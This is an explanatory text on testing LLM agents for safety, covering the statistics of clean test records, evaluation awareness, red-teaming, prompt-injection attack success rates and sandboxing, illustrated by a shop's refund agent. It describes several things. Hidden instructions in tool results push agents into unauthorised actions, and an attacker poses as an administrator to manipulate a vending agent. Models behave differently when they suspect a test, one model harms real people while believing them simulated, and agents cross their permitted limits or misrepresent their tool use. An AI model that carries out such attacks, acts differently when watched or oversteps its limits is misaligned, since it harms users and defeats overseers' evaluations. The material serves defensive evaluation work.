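The safety results were more encouraging. Recent models broke the four $\tau$-bench constraints, one of which requires identity verification, far less often than older models. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1%. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and an LLM judged the violations.

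### The bound from a clean record

When an agent has never broken a rule in testing, its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. If the true rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. A high $p$ makes a clean record unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out every $p$ that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time, which leaves an upper limit:

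$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

The shop's 300 clean conversations therefore show that the agent refunds too early in fewer than about 1% of conversations, but not that it almost never does so. An agent that breaks the rule once in a thousand conversations would pass the same test 74% of the time. In a shop with 10,000 such conversations a day, it would issue about ten early refunds.

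The limit also depends on how the shop runs the test. If the shop decides in advance to accept one failure, it needs about 473 clean or failed runs in total, instead of 300, to reach the same 1% limit. If it changes the prompt after a failure, it has a new agent, and the old agent's clean runs no longer count. Repeating the test until a batch comes out clean makes the limit invalid. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing a batch of 300, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one batch in ten.

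A thousand copies of the agent, each taking one minute per conversation, would finish three million runs in 50 hours. Writing three million conversations that really differ from one another is much harder.

### Correlated tasks

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the runs are independent. The shop's 300 conversations might consist of 30 scenarios with ten runs each. If the agent mishandles a scenario, it may do so in most of the ten runs, so the runs after the first add little information.

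A rough correction comes from survey research, where people in one household tend to give similar answers. For scenarios with $m$ runs each and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same scenario, the number of independent runs that would be equally informative is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 conversations are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to 5.3%. If the ten runs always agree, $\rho$ is 1, the conversations are equivalent to 30 independent ones, and the limit is 9.5%. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. For a model with no violations, the upper limit would be 2.3% if all 130 runs were independent and 10.9% if the repeats added no information.

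The tester cannot estimate $\rho$ from a clean record, because every run has the same result, and so has to assume a value. Runs from different scenarios can also be correlated. If one LLM plays every simulated customer, all 300 may write politely and in full sentences, and the test would miss a fault that appears only with curt customers. A cautious tester counts scenarios instead of runs, and treats even that count as optimistic.

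### Very high reliability

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before anyone tested LLM agents. The US aviation regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot establish failure rates this low. They also examined a popular workaround, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. If the versions fail independently, the chance that most of them fail together is tiny. But at such low rates, showing that they fail independently also takes an infeasible amount of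 testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They pointed out that if a long failure-free period is the only evidence about a system, the chance of another failure-free period of the same length is only about even. For the refund agent, this follows from treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test. After $n$ clean conversations, the probability that the next $n$ are clean is

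$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1}$$

which for 300 conversations is 50.1%. Someone with good reason to expect a low failure rate from the start could be more confident, but that confidence would come from the other evidence and not from the test.

A shop needs less reliability than aviation does. It may accept one early refund in 10,000 conversations, a rate that about 30,000 independent clean runs could support. The 1993 results matter more for agents that could cause a catastrophe by failing once.

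### Forecasting rare failures

Testers can learn more from each run by recording more than whether it passed or failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted output. A query that looks harmless after one try may still have an elicitation probability of one in a thousand. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so the method forecasts how high those probabilities will be.

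Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, among the riskiest queries, $-\log Q(n)$ falls roughly as a power of $n$, so its logarithm plotted against $\log n$ is roughly a straight line. They fit this line to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extend it to larger $n$.

For example, suppose the shop finds that one customer message in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of causing an early refund, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so multiplying $n$ by ten multiplied $-\log Q(n)$ by two thirds. If the pattern continues, one message in 10,000 will have at least a 4.6% chance of causing an early refund, and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance. The shop could make this forecast without having seen any early refunds, if it had a way to estimate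 the small probabilities.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the figure was 72%, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a large margin for anyone deciding whether to release an agent, but testers who have only a clean record of 900 runs can infer nothing about such queries beyond the rule of three.

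Applying the method to agents would be harder. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed text directly from the model's token probabilities. Many different conversations can end in an early refund, so the shop would have to run each conversation many times to estimate the probability of a refund. The forecast helps when a test has too few queries, but it assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it doesn't help when the test customers are unlike the real ones.

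### Changed users and tools

The second premise is about resemblance, and no number of runs can make up for its failure. If a share $q$ of real conversations is of a kind that the tests left out, the tests put no limit on the agent's failures there. The limit for all conversations becomes

$$p_{\text{real}} \le q + (1-q)\,p_{\text{test}}$$

If 2% of the shop's customers write in a language that none of the tests used, the 1% limit from 300 clean runs rises to about 3%. Three million clean runs would lower it only to 2%.

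Real use becomes less like the tests over time. Customers learn what the agent can do and ask for more, the Christmas season brings requests about gifts that someone else paid for, and the company behind `verify_identity` changes the format of its results. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation at intervals and generating new variants of the tasks instead of keeping a fixed set.

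Test data can also be too regular. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recounts a case described by the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the database passed its tests even though it no longer stored data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program could calculate them instead of storing them. This would not work for real users, whose data can't be calculated. Nobody had written down the requirement to store whatever users supply. Lorica treats that omission as a separate fault, which more varied test data would not have corrected.

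### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise differences between test and real conversations. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgement, right or wrong, that it is being tested. It casts doubt on the second premise because the behaviour that a tester sees might occur only in tests. Researchers measure it by asking the model, reading its written reasoning, and examining its internal activity.

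OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) includes measurements of the first two kinds. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of conversations, the model labelled nearly 100% of those from traditional tests and 5.4% of those from real use as evaluations. The first figure means little without the second, because a model that labelled every conversation an evaluation would score 100% on tests without being able to tell the two apart.

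A model that can identify tests when asked may not mention them unprompted. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from AISI for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests may therefore miss most cases. However, a direct question also prompts the model to consider whether it is being tested, which it might not have done otherwise.

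Researchers can look inside a model for signs that it recognises a test, even if its output doesn't mention one. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that such probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about this difference, but not that the information affects the output.

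Anthropic also tries to measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's choices. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't report how much these choices changed or whether they became better or worse.

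AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports a higher figure. In 96% of runs of a single test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may not have concluded that it was, but the figure makes it hard to assume that it treated the test as ordinary work.

Models can also be wrong about whether they are being tested. In July 2026, during one of AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real people outside the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute cannot be certain when the agent believed it was in a test.

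### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still be easy to evaluate if it behaved the same way whether or not it was being tested. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave.

The experiments so far show large effects in some models and little or none in others. In peralice's quick experiment, the line about a benchmark sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) also reports that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

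Models sometimes behave worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. They compared each model's success rate in tests with its success rate on similar decisions in real use, and all six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring.

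Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Telling them they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the aim of the test changed the success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated aim was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may help to explain peralice's result, because the added line told Fable 5.2 that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", which hints at the aim as well as revealing that it is a test.

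A shop's refund tests might therefore make the agent look better or worse than it is, depending on how the model interprets the test's purpose, so the shop can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a few points from every score. Failures in a test also deserve different treatment from successes. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

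### Realistic tests and replays of real use

One response is to make tests resemble real work more closely. OpenAI built adversarial tests from incidents observed in its own long-running agents, and found that improving a model's performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. Such tests start from situations that are known to occur, but they cover only kinds of failure that have already happened.

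OpenAI has also developed a method called deployment simulation, which replays real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off just after one of the user's messages.
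3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
5. After the new model's release, measure the same rates in real use and compare them with the forecast.

The replayed conversations are real up to the last reply, so they give the model few signs that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

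OpenAI researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and used a method called deployment simulation to forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Across several releases, half of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate it later observed. When a rate changed by at least that factor, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of prompts that had caused trouble in the past. Deployment simulation had an advantage where rates changed, but on the researchers' main statistical measure it was no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as the previous model.

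The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The real rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, particularly in how the tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked for. Without those differences between environments, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

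Agents depend on tools much more than chatbots do. Running the real tools again could be dangerous, since a replayed refund might pay out real money, so OpenAI has a second LLM imitate their results. OpenAI tried this on 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. The imitation improved greatly once the second LLM had access to the project's files and a database of past tool results. A program could then distinguish simulated runs from real ones hardly better than chance.

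Replaying a single reply is useful for testing the refund rule, because an agent breaks the rule in a single step. The shop could take every past conversation up to a point where nobody had verified the customer, and check whether the new agent calls `process_refund` next. But the earlier part of each conversation comes from the old agent. If the new one asks different questions, it will reach situations that the old records don't contain.

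Replay cannot reveal very rare failures either. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses red-teaming for rarer risks. Outside evaluators usually have no access to private conversations, so OpenAI also tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of chats. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so outside evaluators could still learn something useful from it.

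### Changing the model's internal representations

Researchers can also change the model itself. They look for activation patterns associated with suspecting a test, suppress them while the model runs, and see whether its behaviour changes. This examines evaluation invariance directly, because the task stays the same.

The Longterm Wiki summarises an Anthropic experiment of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Suppressing certain internal features reduced the share of cases in which the model said it was being tested from 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the feature, and raised the rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The original 0% rate of misaligned behaviour had therefore depended at least partly on those features.

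It is harder to say why. One of the features responded to fake or suspicious content in general, so suppressing it may have made the model less wary of harmful requests as well as less likely to suspect a test. Suppressing any part of a network might also degrade its behaviour, so researchers need to compare the result with the effect of equally large changes to unrelated features. Even in a well-controlled experiment, the altered model's failure rate does not predict that of the unaltered model customers will use. The rule of three also applies to the altered model. If the shop's agent had no failures in 300 conversations with the suspicion suppressed, its failure rate under that intervention could still be as high as 1%.

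## Red-teaming: searching for failures

Red-teaming is a deliberate search for inputs or situations that make an agent misbehave. Test runs estimate how often an agent fails on the usual mix of conversations, but an impostor can choose what to send. If one message in a million makes the refund agent pay without checking, ordinary customers will almost never send it, but an impostor who finds it can send it every day.

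A red team is looking for an input $x$ whose trace $\tau_x$ violates the property:

$$\exists x:\; \tau_x \not\models \varphi$$

Red teams and model checkers both look for counterexamples, but a model checker can finish and report that none exists. A red team tries some thousands of a practically endless number of possible inputs and stops when time or money runs out. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most an empirical test can do for a defence is fail to prove that it is broken.

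A counterexample from a red team is also less repeatable. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models, and many did not work again, since an LLM agent may act differently each time. Even so, a single early refund shows that the agent can break the rule.

### Hostile users, hidden instructions and ordinary temptation

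Red teams look for three kinds of failure, which Seah and colleagues tested separately in their joint exercise:

- Harmful requests come from the person using the agent. At the shop, an impostor might ask for Ann's refund and claim to be a supervisor who can waive the identity check. People call it jailbreaking when a user gets a model past its safety restrictions.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the agent reads while working for an honest user. If `lookup_order` returns a note that a customer typed at checkout, a thief could use the note to tell the agent that the check has already succeeded.
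- Ordinary situations can tempt an agent to break a rule although nobody is attacking it. The identity service might be down while Ann, who is plainly upset, waits for her money.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override the developer's instructions, and "indirect" prompt injection for instructions in third-party content. "Prompt injection" on its own usually means the indirect kind.

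Prompt injection is possible because the scaffold appends tool results to the same prompt that holds the shop's instructions. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and a tool result has no authority. Training makes the model likely to follow this ranking but does not guarantee it, so an attacker looks for text that will make the model follow instructions in a tool result anyway.

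Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of ordinary temptation that Gray Swan ran on the company's model Beam. In a hacking exercise that Beam could solve within the permitted limits, it stayed inside them in all five runs. When the only solution lay outside the limits, it crossed them in four of five runs. These samples are very small, and even five runs without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%. The contrast still suggests testing the shop's agent by making `verify_identity` time out and seeing what the agent does next.

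### Experts, competitions and automated attackers

Human experts work from experience and from lists of known techniques. Reflection paid two companies for 1,500 hours of red-teaming and made more than 2,000 attempts in its own testing, which was guided by a list of 19 attack families. People are good at noticing weaknesses that aren't on any list, but they are slow and expensive.

A public competition recruits many more people by offering prizes. Organisers build simulated workplaces, hide the names of the models, and let participants revise their attacks after seeing how the agent responds. Successful attacks can then become a test set for later models.

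Automated attackers are either fixed or adaptive. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the fixed attacker has no information about the defence and shows every agent the same pop-up and landing page. The adaptive attacker can query the defended agent for up to ten rounds and improve the attack after each one. Most adaptive attacks share this loop of proposing a text, trying it, scoring the result and proposing a better one. To find improvements, some use an LLM to suggest variations on the best attempts so far, some use the target's weights to calculate which changes would help, and some train the attacking model through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for successful attacks.

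OpenAI trained its attacker, GPT-Red, in this last way. Wallace and colleagues had it play against several defending models that were training at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of tricks. GPT-Red was allowed to change only one tool result or a few unprivileged files, and automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these limits. Without such checks, an attacker can succeed by using powers that no real criminal would have, much as a model checker can return a counterexample that depends on an impossible aircraft.

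OpenAI then set GPT-Red against a real LLM agent that ran a vending machine in its office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over 100 dollars and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A refund agent that relies on senders' own claims about who they are could have the same weakness.

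### From AgentHarm and AgentDojo to adaptive attacks

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that influenced later work, contains 110 malicious tasks, or 440 with variants, in 11 categories of harm, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The agent must use two to eight simulated tools, and the score measures how much of the harmful task it completes, so a model that agrees to help but does the task badly scores low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5% when asked directly and 68.7% when the request was placed in a standard jailbreak template. On the tasks it did not refuse, it performed about as well as on harmless versions, so the jailbreak had not made it less competent.

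AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection. In each test, the user makes a harmless request and the attack arrives in a tool's output. Developers could easily run its ready-made attacks and compare the results, but by mid-2025 such fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models.

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a red-teaming competition sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to commit every kind of violation they were asked to produce. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks through the chat. A team that tests its agent only by chatting with it would therefore miss the more successful type of attack.

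Nasr and colleagues then showed that a fixed test set can make defences look much stronger than they are. They designed adaptive attacks for each of 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against most of the defences, the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. One of the defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on its task. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against defences of this type as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded over 95% of the time. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

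Dziemian and colleagues describe a late-2025 competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. To count as successful, most attacks had to make the agent do something harmful without revealing it in its final reply to the user. At the shop, this would mean refunding a thief at the end of a chat that looks normal. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers showed participants the earlier part of the conversation and told them exactly which action to aim for, which a real attacker would have to find out.

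### Success rates in 2026

By autumn 2026, human attacks from these competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) asked whether this meant prompt injection was solved. Their attacker consists of 16 LLM agents in eight teams, which share notes and a ranking of the best attacks so far. In each of 100 scenarios, it tries to make the target call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records a blood pressure reading when the user asked to book a tutor.

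The table lists their results alongside others from 2026. *GPT-Red* reports the figure for GPT-5.6, and *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports one for Claude Sonnet 5 that covers only compliance documents.

| Model attacked | Attack | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive, 150 queries | 13% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive, 320 queries | 34% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
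| Kimi K3 | Adaptive, 150 queries | 95% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Adaptive, 150 queries | 99% of scenarios | Kurakin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | One fixed message | 0.0% of runs | Reflection |
| Beam | One fixed message | 3.1% of runs | Reflection |
| GPT-5.6 | Adaptive, by GPT-Red | Under 4% of attempts | Wallace and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Text hidden in documents | 10.7% on average | *When the Spec Sheet Lies* |

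The tests differ too much for these figures to be used to rank the models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash looks perfect in one row and almost defenceless in another. Much of that gap probably comes from differences between the attackers, but some may come from differences in their goals. Reflection's fixed message, based on AgentDojo, contains a plainly harmful request, such as forwarding a security code, which a model may refuse even when it would obey a harmless stray instruction.

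In their main experiment, Kurakin and colleagues also switched off the defences that Google normally places around its models, and their strongest attacker succeeded in 97 of 100 scenarios. A smaller trial left those defences on, but it also used AgentDojo's scenarios, a weaker attacker and only 25 queries. In that trial, the attack succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. The high success rates therefore show what a strong attacker can do to an unprotected model, and are weaker evidence about a complete product.

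### The arithmetic of persistence

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed if the attacker repeats it. The attacker's chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is called pass@k. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The 0.5% and 8.5% rows below use the lowest and highest success rates from the late-2025 competition.

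| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario if they spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one attack should have succeeded in about 30 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. Some scenarios were evidently much harder than the average suggests, and repeating a similar idea adds little to the chance of success.

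An attacker that learns from its earlier attempts can do better than one whose attempts are independent. Kurakin and colleagues' strongest attacker broke Gemini 4 Argon in 13 of 100 scenarios within 150 queries. If every query had the same chance of success, it would have broken about 26 scenarios within 320 queries, but it broke 34.

### Why a success rate needs a budget

The attacker's budget covers the number of attempts, and also the attacker's skill, computing power and access to the target. Gemini 3.8 Flash shows how much the budget matters. Kurakin and colleagues attacked this one model in the same 100 scenarios with different budgets:

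| Attacking model | Queries | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 150 | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 150 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, able to read the target's reasoning | 150 | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 150 | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 320 | 90% |

Both 24% and 90% are accurate success rates for attacks on this model. Neither is a property of the model alone, so readers need the other columns to interpret them.

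The attack success rate also depends on the unit being counted. In the spring 2025 competition, attacks succeeded in 12.7% of user sessions on average, but in about 3.4% of individual attempts (62,000 of 1.8 million). Reflection reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of scenarios in which at least one of up to 200 attempts succeeds. When Gray Swan's automated attacker tried prompt injection on Beam, individual attempts rarely worked, but the search eventually succeeded in most scenarios. The share of scenarios is therefore the more useful measure for a business that expects persistent attackers.

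As with other safety scores, an agent can look secure because it does little. Reflection notes that Nemotron 3 Ultra, one of the models in its comparison, had a low attack success rate partly because it completed few tasks even when nobody attacked it.

### "We red-teamed it and found nothing"

Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with 150 queries for each, and broke none of them. If those 15,000 queries were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.02% per query. The attacker was competent, since it had broken 89% of scenarios against an older model. But a stronger attacker with the same number of queries broke 13 scenarios, so the first result reflected the limits of one attacker and was not a reliable guide to how the next would perform.

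A report of "nothing found" becomes informative when it says who searched, for what and how hard. The shop should ask about at least these points:

- Effort means attempts and hours per scenario, and whether successes were still arriving when the search stopped. In the late-2025 competition, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off.
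- Access means what the attackers knew and could see. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers about every defence. Against one defence, their automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.
- Skill needs evidence. The shop could weaken a copy of its agent in a known way and see whether the red team finds the weakness. A team that misses it has told the shop little about the real agent.
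- Scope means the routes and goals that the team tried. A team that used only the chat window has not tested the order notes.

With these details, a failed search gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. If ten skilled people who knew the defences spent 500 hours without obtaining an early refund, few thieves would do the same for a 24-dollar mug. But a thief may be able to avoid that work by copying an attack that somebody else developed for a different company's agent. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others.

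### Whether fixes generalise

Developers reply that red-teaming is meant to find failures so that they can fix them. A fix is worth much more if it also stops attacks that nobody has tried yet, and the evidence on whether a fix does this varies with how the developer makes it.

Defences trained on a fixed collection of attacks have a poor record. Nasr and colleagues tested three, and all failed against adaptive attacks. For one of them, the attackers' success rate rose from 2% with AgentDojo's standard attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Extra instructions in the prompt have done no better. When Reflection added a short policy telling Beam to treat tool results as data, the success rate of its fixed attack message fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. The policy helped against that message, but the prompt-based defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had performed just as well against fixed attacks.

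Training against an attacker that keeps adapting has worked better. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some sets of tasks, and all agentic coding, from the training. Depending on the test, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these unfamiliar attacks. It resisted 95.9% of attacks in one especially effective class, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. The gains extend beyond the training examples, although a large share of attacks still succeeded in the hardest tests.

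GPT-Red helped train GPT-5.6 and supplied most of the attacks in these tests, so the results may not carry over to an attacker with a different style. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks in a test set from the late-2025 competition, but those attacks were written for older models. Recent Gemini models had passed a similar test before Kurakin and colleagues' attacker broke them. Better models also make better attackers. Gemini 4 Argon was both the hardest target and the strongest attacker in that study.

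After a fix, the shop should therefore start a new search against the changed agent. Rerunning the old attack is still useful for checking whether a later change has brought the fault back, but it cannot show that a reworded attack would fail. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both recommend adding defences outside the model instead of relying on its training alone.

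## Sandboxes: containing an agent while it is tested

Testers have to let the refund agent act to find out whether it can break its rule. If they gave it the live version of `process_refund`, every early refund they provoked would cost the shop money. They therefore run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what it can affect.

### What a sandbox limits

The sandbox holds the agent's tools, while the model usually runs elsewhere. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes this arrangement for Inspect, the institute's open-source software for running evaluations. When the model requests a command, Inspect sends it to the sandbox and collects the result. An agent could try to attack Inspect by planting something in a result. AISI treats this as a future risk and is considering defences.

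A complete sandbox for the refund agent would set five limits:

- Files: the agent can read and change a copy of the shop's database, but not the original.
- Processes: programs that the agent starts run only inside the sandbox, with a cap on memory and computing time.
- Network: connections go only to approved addresses, such as a test version of the identity service.
- Credentials: any passwords or keys that the agent can find work only on test systems.
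- Effects on other people: no payment, email or message reaches anyone who has not agreed to take part.

AISI classifies isolation along three axes. The tooling axis covers which tools the model may call and whether it can run code, the host axis covers whether it can escape to the machine that runs the sandbox, and the network axis covers its contact with outside systems. Effects on other people have no separate axis because they pass through the tools or the network, and a tester who has checked all three axes can still overlook them. For example, an agent with a `send_message` tool and a list of real customers can upset people without escaping the sandbox.

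### Containers, virtual machines and simulated tools

Sandboxes that let an agent run code are mostly containers or virtual machines. A container is a group of processes that the operating system gives a separate view of files, other processes and the network. It shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel may get out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by a program called a hypervisor. An agent that takes over this kernel still has to get past the hypervisor, which usually has fewer openings for an attack. AISI's toolkit supports containers through Docker Compose and Kubernetes, and virtual machines through Proxmox, which AISI recommends for high-risk tests.

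Testers can also replace the agent's tools with simulated ones. A simulated `process_refund`, for example, is an ordinary function that changes a toy database and has no connection to a bank. Alternatively, a second LLM can make up the tool results, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, so testers don't have to program every tool.

| | Isolation | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Moderate: one kernel flaw may be enough to get out | High: real programs and files | Low: starts quickly, and many fit on one machine |
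| Virtual machine | Strong: the agent must also get past the hypervisor | High: whole operating systems and networks | Higher: needs more memory and starts more slowly |
| Programmed simulation of tools | Very strong, if the agent cannot run code | Limited to what the programmer foresaw | A programmer's time for each tool |
| Tools imitated by an LLM | Very strong, if the imitating model has no real tools | Broad, but results may contradict one another | Little programming, but an extra model call for each tool call |

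A simulated tool might report that order 17 has been refunded and, three calls later, list the payment as still due. The agent's reaction to this contradiction would give the shop little evidence of how the agent behaves with a real database.

The isolation ratings apply only to the routes each method closes. For example, a virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the computer it runs on but not anyone the agent can reach online.

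### Protecting the world and resembling it

A sandbox should keep the test from affecting the real world while resembling that world closely enough for the results to apply there, and these aims conflict. If the shop blocks all network access, a test customer's refund cannot reach a real bank account, but the agent is also not tested against the real identity service, with its delays and odd error messages. A bare environment may also make it easier for the model to recognise a test.

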